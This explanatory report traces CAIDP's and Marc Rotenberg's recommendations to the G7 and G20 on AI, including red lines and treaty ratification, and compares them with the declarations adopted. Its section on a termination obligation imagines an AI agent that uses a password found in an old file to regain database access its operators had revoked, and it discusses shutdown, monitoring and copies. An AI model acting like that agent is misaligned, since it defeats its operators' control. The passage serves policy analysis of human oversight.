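# Marc Rotenberg's advocacy on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and G20 AI commitments

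## Rotenberg, his organisation, and how the G7 and G20 make commitments on AI

Marc Rotenberg is a lawyer and the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, DC. CAIDP has sent recommendations on artificial intelligence to the G20, a forum of major developed and emerging economies, since 2021, and to the G7, a smaller group of wealthy democracies, since 2022. It has asked both groups to set "red lines", or outright prohibitions, on certain uses of AI, and has pressed the G7 to turn AI companies' voluntary promises into law.

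Rotenberg helped to produce some of the texts he writes about, so he knows them first-hand and has a stake in their success. His *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) is a commentary on the Council of Europe's treaty on AI (the AI Treaty), and its author's note lists him as executive director of CAIDP and adjunct professor at Georgetown Law. He sat on both of the bodies that prepared the treaty, an expert group and the committee that followed it. According to the American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg*, he had earlier helped to draft the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from which the G20 took its own.

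CAIDP assesses national AI policies, trains people who want to work in the field, and advises governments and international organisations. It is best known for the AI and Democratic Values Index, a yearly survey of AI policies around the world. CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy* lists Merve Hickok, who lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan, as president of the board and policy director. She also heads CAIDP's Policy Group, which, according to CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group*, has a team for the G7 and G20. Older documents give other titles. A biography filed with the US Congress, *Merve Hickok, CAIDP Chair and Research Director* (2023), predates her presidency, and Georgetown Law's biography of Rotenberg still calls him CAIDP's president.

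CAIDP has two prominent figures and a large staff, so a text is Rotenberg's own only if it carries his signature or byline. He and Hickok both signed CAIDP's statement to the G7 summit of June 2025, so it is his as well as hers. A statement that carries only the organisation's name is CAIDP's position, and Rotenberg's only in the sense that he runs CAIDP. Colleagues also speak for themselves. When companies signed voluntary AI pledges with the US government in September 2023, Hickok called the pledges insufficient (University of Michigan School of Information, *Hickok*, 2023), and that judgement is hers.

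### How the two groups reach a commitment

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G20 consists of 19 countries, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, plus the European Union and the African Union. The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). The G20 also has no permanent secretariat.

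The G7 and G20 each have a presidency, which passes to another member each year. The country in the chair hosts the summit, organises the preparatory meetings and, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do* explains, sets the agenda. France, which chairs the G7 in 2026, arranged the year around seven ministerial tracks, one of them for digital affairs, and almost 60 working groups.

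A commitment on AI usually starts in a working group, where officials prepare a text. The ministers responsible for digital policy then debate it and publish a declaration. Meanwhile the sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, negotiate the document that the leaders will issue at the summit and decide how much of the ministers' work to include. CAIDP's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence* describes this sequence for the G20, where a separate track under the finance ministers runs alongside. Negotiations continue until shortly before the summit. The 2026 calendar from T20 U.S. (2026), the American edition of a network of think tanks that advises the G20, lists the last sherpa meeting on 11–12 December and the leaders' summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

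The G20 decides by consensus, according to *The G20*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). A statement about AI reaches the final declaration only if the United States, China, Russia and the European Union can all accept it, which favours general wording over anything a government might later find inconvenient. The G7 has fewer members with more in common, so it can go into more detail.

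Neither the G7 nor the G20 can make law, so a leaders' declaration creates no offence, gives no regulator a new power and places no legal duty on a company. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that although the G20 can't compel anyone, national governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. Her article concerns the American G20 presidency's decision to press members in September 2026 not to set up new bodies for overseeing AI. A government would be unlikely to spend three months negotiating over G20 wording if it thought the wording had no effect.

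The presidency also rotates every year, so a request accepted under one chair can drop off the agenda under the next. The G20 tries to soften this with a "troika" of the past, present and incoming chairs. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump's 2026 G20 Agenda* recounts that this arrangement broke down in 2026 because the United States excluded South Africa, its predecessor, from the process.

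### Where an outside group can enter

CAIDP has no vote in any of these negotiations. Like any organisation, it can write to the people who do, but governments do not have to answer. In 2021 it wrote to the G20's Digital Economy Task Force, which dealt with AI at the time, and wrote again before the leaders' summit in Rome. In February 2026 it sent recommendations to the French presidency of the G7.

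CAIDP also writes to the G7 countries' data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law. They hold their own yearly meeting and issue their own statements. Unlike the G7 itself, each has legal powers in its own country.

Outside organisations can also seek influence through the official "engagement groups", in which businesses, trade unions, think tanks and others advise the governments. Civil society's groups are the C7 for the G7 and the C20 for the G20. The C20 became official in 2013, during Russia's presidency, according to the Brazilian government's *Social Participation*. Each group's members agree on recommendations and give them to the country holding the presidency.

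CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 2023 C7 had some 700 representatives from more than 70 countries, divided into six working groups. CAIDP joined the group on open and resilient societies. On 12 April 2023, about five weeks before the Hiroshima summit, C7 representatives met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and gave him their communiqué. A letter is unlikely to bring such close access, but CAIDP was only one of hundreds of participants. When a demand in a C7 or C20 text resembles one of CAIDP's, that alone does not show that CAIDP put it there. CAIDP has at times lobbied the engagement group itself. In 2023, it asked the C20 to take up its red lines and present them to the G20 leaders.

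The country holding the chair influences how much access outside groups get. France included 13 engagement groups in its G7 year. The United States cut most engagement groups from the G20 process in 2026, although the think tanks went ahead with their own programme and summit. Even in 2023, a more open year, CAIDP found access limited, and in February it asked the G7 for "meaningful opportunities for public input".

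### The commitments on AI, 2019 to 2023

In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD and six other countries adopted a recommendation on AI. The following month the G20's trade and digital ministers, meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, agreed on principles based on it, which were the G20's first common text on AI. Under these principles, people who develop and use AI should be fair and accountable, make decisions transparently and respect the rule of law, privacy, equality and labour rights. At the Osaka summit the leaders then committed themselves to a "human-centered approach to AI" but only welcomed the "non-binding G20 AI Principles". CAIDP often calls the principles the G20 AI Guidelines.

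CAIDP traces the G7 and G20 commitments on AI to 2016, when Japan held the G7 presidency. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted AI policies that could become a global standard, and his communications minister proposed eight principles that closely resemble the later OECD principles.

Japan chaired the G7 again in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April and called for faster discussion of the new technology. In May, the leaders told ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process", a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The instruction was in paragraph 38 of their Hiroshima communiqué. The group was to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had started. The leaders suggested topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation, and wanted the discussions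 held by the end of the year.

The ministers issued an interim statement on 7 September 2023. On 30 October the leaders published the International Guiding Principles and the International Code of Conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2023) includes both documents as attachments. The Code of Conduct contains eleven voluntary actions, such as identifying risks and labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

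A wider package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, followed in December. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* gives the date as October in its background text and December in its timeline. December must be correct, because on 30 October the G7 leaders instructed ministers to develop the framework "by the end of this year" (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). The digital ministers issued their statement on 1 December, with a further set of guiding principles addressed to everyone involved with AI, and the leaders issued theirs on 6 December.

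### Voluntary and binding rules

Principles, codes of conduct and treaties can cover the same subjects in similar language. They differ in who owes what to whom and what happens after a breach.

| | Voluntary principles | Code of conduct | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | G20 AI Principles | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | AI Treaty |
| Who takes on a duty | Governments, politically but not in law | A developer that chooses to commit | Each state that ratifies |
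| What they owe | Support for general aims | Eleven actions | National laws or other measures that give effect to the treaty |
| To whom | No one in particular | No one in particular, though the public may be watching | The other parties and, through national law, the people affected |
| What follows a breach | Criticism | Criticism | Scrutiny by the other parties and a national oversight body; legal remedies for victims |

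The wording of the texts reflects these differences. The G7 leaders "call on" developers to commit to the Code of Conduct, so developers are free to decline. Most of the AI Treaty's articles open with "Each Party shall", which binds the states that have ratified it.

The treaty in the right-hand column is weaker than the word "binding" may suggest. It binds states, and affects companies only through what those states do. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The procedures Rotenberg lists for implementing it include reports by the parties, a conference of the parties and independent oversight within each country, but no fines or dedicated court. A person harmed by an AI system would therefore depend almost entirely on the national law that the treaty obliges a state to have. Legislatures can also write voluntary principles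 into national law, but they are not obliged to.

### The Universal Guidelines for AI

Much of CAIDP's programme predates the organisation. On 23 October 2018, at a conference in Brussels, a civil society coalition called The Public Voice released the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of twelve principles that Rotenberg helped to draft. The coalition was a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group he had co-founded. More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the guidelines by their release, according to EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018). Promoting the guidelines is still the first goal on CAIDP's list.

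The twelve principles consist of two rights for individuals, eight obligations for institutions and two prohibitions. The rights are to know the basis of an AI decision about oneself and to have a person make the final decision. The obligations include fairness, data quality, cybersecurity and evaluating each system before deploying it. The prohibitions are on secret profiling and "unitary scoring", in which a national government keeps a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents.

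CAIDP's later red line against social scoring follows directly from the second prohibition. That prohibition applies only to governments because, according to the explanatory memorandum (The Public Voice, 2018), competition and regulation might restrain a private company's score, but nothing would counterbalance a government's. Other red lines that CAIDP has put to the G20, such as those on predictive policing and biometric identification, are not among the twelve principles.

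The last principle is the termination obligation. In the original text, the institution that set up an AI system has "an affirmative obligation to terminate the system" once "human control of the system is no longer possible". The memorandum calls this "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system" and explains that the obligation presumes systems must remain within human control.

The duty falls on the institution that set the system up, so an operator cannot blame the machine. But the text does not define human control or specify who decides when it has been lost. An institution that has lost control of a system may also be unable to switch it off. To be effective, the obligation has to include keeping a means of shutdown that works when ordinary control has failed, but the guidelines do not state this. They are also narrower in scope than their name implies, because the memorandum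 limits them to systems that affect people's rights.

By the test above, the Universal Guidelines are the weakest kind of voluntary principles, because no government adopted them. Their drafters wanted them "adopted in national law and international agreements". In June 2025, Hickok and Rotenberg asked the G7 leaders for a termination obligation.

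## What CAIDP asked of the G20, and what the G20 adopted

Between March 2021 and the New Delhi summit of September 2023, CAIDP made five statements on the G20's AI policy, three to G20 officials or leaders and two to the C20. CAIDP's G20 page has unsigned passages from all five, so they count as the organisation's positions.

### The five statements

On 17 March 2021, CAIDP addressed the G20's Digital Economy Task Force. It praised the 2019 principles and asked the G20 to endorse red lines for uses of AI that "violate fundamental freedoms" and to focus on fairness, accountability and transparency in all AI systems, particularly in public services. CAIDP pointed to European precedents. More than 100 members of the European Parliament had recently backed red lines, and that same week the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers had adopted a declaration on protecting human rights when public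 authorities use AI.

On 30 September CAIDP wrote to the C20 about gender. It repeated both requests and added an argument about discrimination, citing a United Nations report as evidence that the data used by AI systems can be "faulty, discriminatory, out of date or irrelevant". Systems that rely on such data can be biased by gender and race. The C20 had already called for a "gender transformative lens" on all policies, and CAIDP applied that aim to AI.

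CAIDP wrote to the G20 on 27 October 2021, days before the leaders met in Rome. It asked for a strong statement against algorithmic bias in the leaders' declaration. It also asked for red lines on practices such as social scoring and "remote biometric identification", which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Its third request was for governments to set up procurement processes for AI that protect fundamental rights. This was probably the easiest of the three to carry out, because a government can often change what it buys without passing a law that binds private companies.

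CAIDP (2023) announced its next recommendations to the C20 in a newsletter of 6 March. It asked civil society groups to press the leaders for red lines on social scoring, mass surveillance, biometric categorisation and predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It asked for new laws to ensure algorithmic transparency and limit bias, whereas in 2021 it had asked only for a statement about bias.

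CAIDP's last letter went to the leaders before they met in New Delhi on 9–10 September 2023. It restated the requests for red lines, transparency laws and a weapons ban, and added five recommendations:

- implement the 2019 principles;
- promote fairness, accountability and transparency, especially in public services;
- agree on good practice for buying AI systems, with safeguards for people's rights;
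- make AI less harmful to the environment;
- create rules for assessing the ethical impact of AI, so as to limit risks and prevent harm.

CAIDP cited the C20's policy priorities in support. The passages it quoted are about ethical technology and better data on marginalised communities, and they contain no prohibitions.

### The requests beside the declarations

The G20 leaders' Rome declaration of 31 October 2021 included a two-sentence paragraph on AI. The leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" with attention to small firms and start-ups, and welcomed a collection of policy examples on how such firms can adopt AI.

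In paragraph 61 of the New Delhi declaration, the G20 leaders listed matters that "must be addressed", including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, regulation, human oversight and biases. They reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles, promised to cooperate on international governance and chose a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach".

| CAIDP's request | Rome, 2021 | New Delhi, 2023 |
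|---|---|---|
| Red lines for certain uses | Absent | Absent |
| Action against algorithmic bias | Absent | Partly echoed: "biases" are on the list of matters to address |
| Procurement rules that protect rights | Absent | Absent |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency, especially in public services | Partly echoed: general support for a fair digital economy and "human-centric" public services | Adopted in general terms, without the emphasis on public services |
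| Laws on algorithmic transparency | No request yet | Partly echoed: transparency and regulation are on the list, with no promise of a law |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | No request yet | Absent |
| Ethical impact assessments | No request yet | Absent |
| Lower environmental impact of AI | No request yet | Absent |
| Implementation of the 2019 principles | Adopted, though not one of CAIDP's three recommendations to the summit | Partly echoed: the leaders reaffirmed their commitment |

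The G20 came closest to CAIDP's position on principles it had already accepted in 2019, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. It did not come as close on requests that would have required a government to give up a practice or pass a law.

Even a close match in wording is poor evidence of influence. In its October 2021 letter, CAIDP endorsed an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment", quoting language G20 leaders had used at the Riyadh summit in 2020. Four days after the letter, the leaders used similar wording again in Rome, calling for an "open, fair and non-discriminatory digital economy".

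The October letter also probably came too late to change much on AI. The G20 digital ministers had met in Trieste on 5 August 2021, and the policy examples for small firms that the leaders welcomed in Rome were an annex to the ministers' declaration. The March statement to the task force came early enough to influence the Rome text, but the red lines it requested are missing from that text too.

CAIDP nevertheless welcomed the outcome. It had some reason to be generous in public, since it depends on governments being willing to read its letters. In the headline of its 31 October 2021 newsletter, CAIDP credited the Rome leaders with advancing AI policy and elevating privacy and gender equality. Privacy and gender equality appear in the declaration, but mostly outside the paragraph on AI, which contains none of CAIDP's three recommendations.

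### Red lines, from 2021 to 2023

CAIDP based its first argument for red lines on the G20's commitments. G20 leaders had repeatedly endorsed human-centric and trustworthy AI. CAIDP argued that some uses of AI were contrary to those goals regardless of safeguards and were likely to "provoke further negative responses", so governments that took their commitments seriously should be willing to rule them out.

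In March 2021 CAIDP described the uses only in general terms, but in October it named social scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. The Rome leaders prohibited neither. They promised to keep working on "challenges such as those related to privacy" and data protection in line with each country's existing law, which left every member free to continue as before.

The G20 made no progress on red lines in 2022 either. CAIDP reproduces one passage from that year's leaders' declaration under the heading of AI, but the passage deals with connectivity, disinformation and data flows and does not mention AI.

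In 2023 CAIDP appealed to the G20 first through the C20 and then directly. Its list had grown to four uses, but its wording was inconsistent. In March it asked the C20 to oppose biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their bodily features. In its letter before New Delhi, it described that earlier request as one about biometric identification, which establishes who a particular person is. The 2023 wording also omitted "remote", which had appeared in 2021. Without that word, a ban could cover police checking a crime-scene fingerprint against a database. Governments could have settled such details in negotiation, but they would have needed to agree on a definition before signing a ban.

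In paragraph 61, the G20 leaders adopted an approach that "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks" of AI. Because this approach balances benefits against risks, a government can defend mass surveillance by pointing to the crimes it prevents. The red line CAIDP wanted would remove that defence by forbidding the use even when it has benefits.

The need for consensus made a prohibition even harder to adopt. China, for instance, would have had to accept a ban on social scoring, and CAIDP's newsletter had listed China's draft law on a social credit system among the top AI policy events of 2022. India had trouble getting any declaration at all. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #127* (2023) described the summit's consensus as unanticipated, in a year when the members had to agree on wording about the war in Ukraine.

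### Whether governments kept their promises

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks what members do after each summit. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) covers 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024. The team chose to assess the promise in paragraph 61 to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". A member scored +1 for doing both, 0 for only promoting cooperation and −1 for doing neither.

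All 19 countries, including China and Russia, and the European Union scored +1, which the researchers convert to 100%. The test was easy to pass, since even a verbal affirmation could count as promoting cooperation under the scoring guidelines. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and its entry in May 2024 into the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. The commitment concerned only cooperation and discussion, so using predictive policing during the year would not have lowered a government's score.

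The earlier *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) applied a stricter standard to the promise to advance the 2019 principles. For full marks, a member needed "strong actions", such as new funding or legislation, in all five policy areas covered by the principles' recommendations to governments: research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Some of those actions also had to help small firms or start-ups. Ten members scored +1, nine scored 0 and South Africa scored −1, for an average of +0.45, or 73%.

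The researchers measured different promises by different tests, so the rise from 73% to 100% does not show that governments became more diligent. The stricter test also did not cover CAIDP's main concerns, because the five policy areas come from the second part of the principles, while human rights, transparency and accountability are in the first. Argentina earned credit for research grants and support for technology companies, which are little evidence of how its government uses AI on its own citizens.

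### The G20 after New Delhi

Brazil, which held the presidency in 2024, focused on AI, sustainable development and inequality. South Africa followed in 2025 with a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, which first met online on 25–26 February. Its plans included an "AI for Africa" initiative to widen access to computing power, training and data.

Ministers and officials met in Cape Town at the end of September. The chair's statement on the task force's work, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), supports "risk-based and human-centric" policies consistent with human rights. It also affirms that jurisdictions "are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", which equally protects countries that want strict rules and countries that want none.

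The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), the chair's statement from the digital ministers' meeting, came nearer to CAIDP's requests than anything the leaders had adopted in Rome or New Delhi. According to the statement, participants committed to "address algorithmic bias" and to develop auditing tools that assess how AI systems perform in use, and they encouraged efforts to reduce AI's impact on the environment. CAIDP had asked for action on bias in 2021 and on the environment in 2023, but so had many others by then. A chair's statement is the presiding country's account of a meeting and carries less weight than a leaders' declaration. The leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles on 22 November and welcomed the task force's work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*.

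The United States took the G20 in another direction in 2026. Its Department of Commerce and the White House science office hosted a two-day meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the start of September. All members agreed to a statement that includes the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), these recommend that governments use existing rules for each sector where appropriate and write new ones only where a technology raises new issues. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) adds that the principles favour rules aimed at demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms.

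The statement does not rule out red lines, since a parliament could ban social scoring and leave enforcement to its existing privacy regulator. CAIDP's request for a new framework of ethical impact assessments fits the statement much less well, because such assessments are meant to find harms before anyone has demonstrated them. The broader premise also differs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", whereas CAIDP had used five statements to ask the G20 for rules specific to AI.

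The ministers agreed on the text but still disagreed over policy. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, raised the dangers of rogue AI models at the meeting. That same month, 20 governments and the European Union adopted a separate *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists it alongside the ministers' statement. Governments that want firmer language on AI can pursue it outside the G20 without needing every member's consent.

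TechRepublic's account of the Chapel Hill meeting quotes officials and technology executives, but not Rotenberg or anyone else from CAIDP. No CAIDP statement to the Brazilian, South African or American presidency is known. CAIDP's list of its statements includes none, but it also omits both 2023 statements, so a later one may exist. CAIDP continued to write to the G7 over the same period. The G20 leaders will decide at the Miami summit how much of the Chapel Hill statement to endorse.

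## What CAIDP asked of the G7, and what the G7 adopted

Between May 2022 and February 2026, CAIDP sent five statements on AI policy to the G7 and a sixth to the G7's data protection authorities. Hickok and Rotenberg signed the statement to the June 2025 Kananaskis summit. At first, CAIDP asked governments to reaffirm their values and measure their progress. By 2025, it wanted them to ratify a treaty, prohibit some uses of AI and require the shutdown of systems that escape human control.

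### The requests before the Code of Conduct

CAIDP first wrote to the G7 on 18 May 2022, about five weeks before the leaders met at Elmau in Germany. According to CAIDP's history of the G7's work, the G7's privacy officials had already stated in 2021 that "'red lines' are needed" for AI systems incompatible with "our values and fundamental rights". But John Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, who counts the commitments that leaders make at each summit, lists none on AI at Elmau in *G7 AI Governance* (2025).

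On 24 February 2023, three months before the Hiroshima summit, CAIDP made five recommendations, including that the G7 reaffirm its values, set "actionable standards" to measure progress, and give the public more chance to comment. The request for standards was probably the most demanding of these. A government can claim to support "human-centric" AI whatever it does, because the phrase doesn't specify anything that can be checked. If a standard required each government to publish a list of the AI systems its agencies use, for instance, outsiders could check who had complied.

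CAIDP also worked through the C7, whose communiqué reached Prime Minister Kishida on 12 April. On 28 April, CAIDP wrote to the G7's digital ministers, the day before their meeting in Takasaki began. Officials had probably settled most of the ministers' declaration by then, so the letter had little chance of changing it.

### Data free flow with trust

CAIDP connected AI with "data free flow with trust", which Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed at Davos in 2019. Under this proposal, data should cross borders freely as long as people can trust that it will stay protected. Some countries restrict transfers of personal data abroad, such as when a German hospital stores its records with an American cloud provider, because the data may have weaker legal protection there.

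The proposal lets countries keep different privacy laws. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) from Takasaki, the ministers acknowledged their "varied approaches to data governance" and aimed to make existing rules work together. One way is to use standard contract terms, in which a company receiving data abroad promises to protect it. Another is to agree on when police and intelligence agencies may obtain data from companies, and the ministers welcomed an OECD declaration on that question. They also endorsed a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, to bring governments and outside groups together on these issues.

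AI developers collect training data from many countries, and a chatbot may send a user's words to a server abroad, so conditions on data transfers can also affect AI. In its June 2025 statement to the data protection authorities, CAIDP linked AI transparency to data free flow with trust and to rights that users can enforce. It noted that these authorities guide how the G7 puts the data-flow proposal into practice. This link gave CAIDP a reason to raise AI with regulators who can enforce the law.

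It is much less useful for red lines. A government could build a social scoring system entirely from its own citizens' data and run it on its own computers, so rules on cross-border data transfers would not affect it.

### What the G7 adopted in 2023

The G7 ministers gave CAIDP the reaffirmation of values it had asked for. At Takasaki they said AI policy should be "human centric and based on democratic values" and opposed using AI to suppress free expression or threaten human rights. They also promised to work together against "digital mass-surveillance" that violates international human rights law. That promise is close to one of CAIDP's red lines, but it covers only surveillance that is already unlawful, and CAIDP wanted governments to outlaw more.

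The leaders made six commitments on AI at Hiroshima, by Kirton's count. They promised to advance international discussions on AI governance and to develop technical standards through open, impartial and inclusive procedures. In paragraph 38 they told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process "in an inclusive manner", which partly met CAIDP's request for public input. But they set no standard for measuring a government's own progress.

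### The requests of 2025 and 2026

CAIDP's next statement to the G7 came on 2 June 2025, two weeks before the summit in Kananaskis, Canada. By then the Code of Conduct had existed for more than a year and a half, and the AI Treaty had been open for signature since September 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg called for laws to back up the voluntary commitments and, as CAIDP summarises the statement, asked the leaders to:

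1. ratify the AI Treaty;
2. set red lines against AI that violates human rights, and a termination obligation for systems that evade human control;
3. ensure transparency, human oversight and "contestability", meaning that people can challenge a decision, for all AI systems that affect rights;
4. adopt the recommendations of the G7's data protection authorities.

Ten days later, on 12 June, CAIDP asked the authorities themselves to:

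1. set red lines against AI systems that breach data protection law or exploit personal data in violation of human rights;
2. endorse a termination obligation;
3. enforce what they had already agreed about children and AI;
4. spell out, in standards that regulators can enforce, what transparency, contestability and human oversight demand;
5. clarify standards for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data while revealing less about the people it describes, within data free flow with trust.

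In the two statements, CAIDP asked the leaders to follow the authorities' advice and asked the authorities to strengthen it. It had some reason to expect the authorities to be sympathetic, because they had already noted the AI Treaty in an October 2024 statement on trustworthy AI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024). They described the treaty as one of the instruments turning policy messages about privacy into law.

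Ratification also meets CAIDP's 2023 demand for measurable progress better than a promise to uphold values, since anyone can check whether a state has ratified a treaty. The other new requests are harder to check. For example, a government could accept "clear red lines" but dispute which systems cross them.

CAIDP wrote to the French presidency on 2 February 2026, almost four months before that year's digital ministers' meeting. This gave officials far more time than the 2023 letter to ministers had.

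### What a termination obligation would require

The Universal Guidelines of 2018 require an institution to terminate an AI system it has set up once human control is "no longer possible". The 2025 request covers systems that "evade human control" and does not specify who must shut them down.

The change of verb could matter. Suppose a company withdraws an AI agent's permission to use a database, and the agent gets back in with a password it found in an old file. The agent has evaded control, but staff can still switch off the server it runs on. The 2025 wording seems to require termination in this case, but the 2018 wording does not.

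Under either wording, a developer would have to prepare before anything went wrong. It would need a reliable way to shut a system down and enough monitoring to notice the system exceeding its limits. Someone would need clear authority to order a shutdown, even if it cost the company a great deal of money. Customers that relied on the system, such as hospitals, would need a way to carry on without it. The developer would also have to find every copy, because stopping one achieves little if another is still running.

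Companies can do some of this already. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds. The company shut them down worldwide, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Anthropic controlled those models, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download can shut down only its own copy.

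CAIDP's requests to the G7 also do not specify how certain a developer must be that a system has evaded control, who checks the developer's judgement, or whether the developer may repair and restart the system. If termination had to be permanent, a company would have a reason not to look closely for signs that its system had evaded control. Allowing a restart after an independent inspection would reduce that problem, though governments would need to find qualified inspectors.

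The data protection authorities could also have difficulty enforcing a termination obligation. They can act when a system mishandles personal data, but an AI system could escape its operators' control without doing so. A general termination obligation would probably need a law that gave the authorities, or another regulator, wider powers.

### Kananaskis and the turn to adoption

The leaders' main text on AI at Kananaskis, the *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025), was about getting more people and businesses to use AI. In it, the leaders promised to speed up adoption in public services and to help small firms go from being "AI-aware to being AI-powered". An attached roadmap covered computing resources, exchanges of skilled workers and practical guidance for businesses. It presented the Hiroshima AI Process as a source of trust that would encourage adoption.

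| CAIDP's request in 2025 | Leaders at Kananaskis, 2025 | Digital ministers in Paris, 2026 | Data protection authorities, June 2025 and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratify the AI Treaty | Absent | Absent | Not asked |
| Red lines | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Termination obligation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Transparency, contestability and human oversight | Partly echoed: transparency and accountability in public services | Partly echoed: transparency and accountability in public procurement | Partly echoed: clear information about data use and support for privacy rights |
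| Enforce principles on AI and children | Not asked | Not asked, but supported principles for children's safety online | Partly echoed: new statements and some enforcement by individual authorities |
| Standards for privacy-enhancing technologies | Not asked | Not asked | Partly echoed: encouraged their use in 2025, without a standard |

The leaders attached conditions to adoption. Governments should respect "human rights and privacy" when using AI in public services, and small firms should adopt AI that respects personal data. These conditions overlap with CAIDP's third request, but they don't give people a new way to challenge a decision.

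Kirton counts 47 commitments in the statement, compared with six on AI at Hiroshima. Only eight of the 47 recognised any risks, whereas 21 of the 24 AI commitments that G7 leaders made at Charlevoix in 2018, their first on the subject, dealt with risks. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much CAIDP gained. One of the six Hiroshima commitments created a process that led to the Code of Conduct, while few of the 47 had much to do with what CAIDP wanted.

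Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, criticised the summit for a related omission, saying that the leaders had mostly left out the governance of the most advanced AI systems, even though the G7 had pioneered voluntary guidelines for the companies that build them.

G7 governments largely kept the digital commitments they made at Kananaskis. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts average compliance at 91%, with the United States at 84%. When CAIDP asked early on for better measurement, it assumed that follow-through needed attention. On these figures, its bigger problem was that the leaders never promised what it wanted.

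### The data protection authorities' response

The authorities met near Ottawa on 18–19 June 2025, a week after CAIDP wrote to them and immediately after the summit. In *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy*, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) told organisations to consider privacy from the start of product design. They recommended assessing risks, collecting only necessary data and considering privacy-enhancing technologies. For children, they suggested limits on tracking and an end to designs that trick users into poor privacy decisions.

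This advice covers several of CAIDP's subjects but does not prohibit any category of AI, although the same authorities had called for red lines four years earlier. Their communiqué welcomed the leaders' statement on AI and quoted at length its promises on adoption, privacy and human rights. The authorities may have thought they could influence the leaders more by holding them to those promises than by asking for bans the leaders had just left out.

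At their Paris meeting on 25–26 June 2026, the authorities discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In their communiqué, they called the systems' "significant autonomy" and "the reduction of human intervention" privacy challenges. These are similar to the concerns behind a termination obligation, but the authorities promised only to keep sharing information. They went further on children, issuing a statement on how to check users' ages without invading their privacy. They also noted that some authorities had taken enforcement action over sexual deepfakes, which are AI-generated fake images of real people.

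### Evian, 2026

At France's meeting of G7 digital ministers on 29 May 2026, the ministers paid more attention to risk than the G7 had at Kananaskis. In their declaration, they made secure AI their first priority and warned that criminals or hostile groups could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons. They planned to discuss how to make different methods of assessing AI risks easier to compare. They also wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks and promoted open AI models, which would be the hardest to recall under a termination obligation.

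Comparable assessments could eventually supply part of what CAIDP meant in 2023 by actionable standards. A government could use them to judge how dangerous a system is, but would still be free to decide whether to allow it. The ministers thanked the engagement groups representing business, technology companies, youth, labour and think tanks, "among others", but did not name the C7.

The G7 leaders endorsed the ministers' declaration at their summit in Evian on 15–17 June, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026). In their statement on economic growth, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI. They also asked the G7's cybersecurity experts to share more information.

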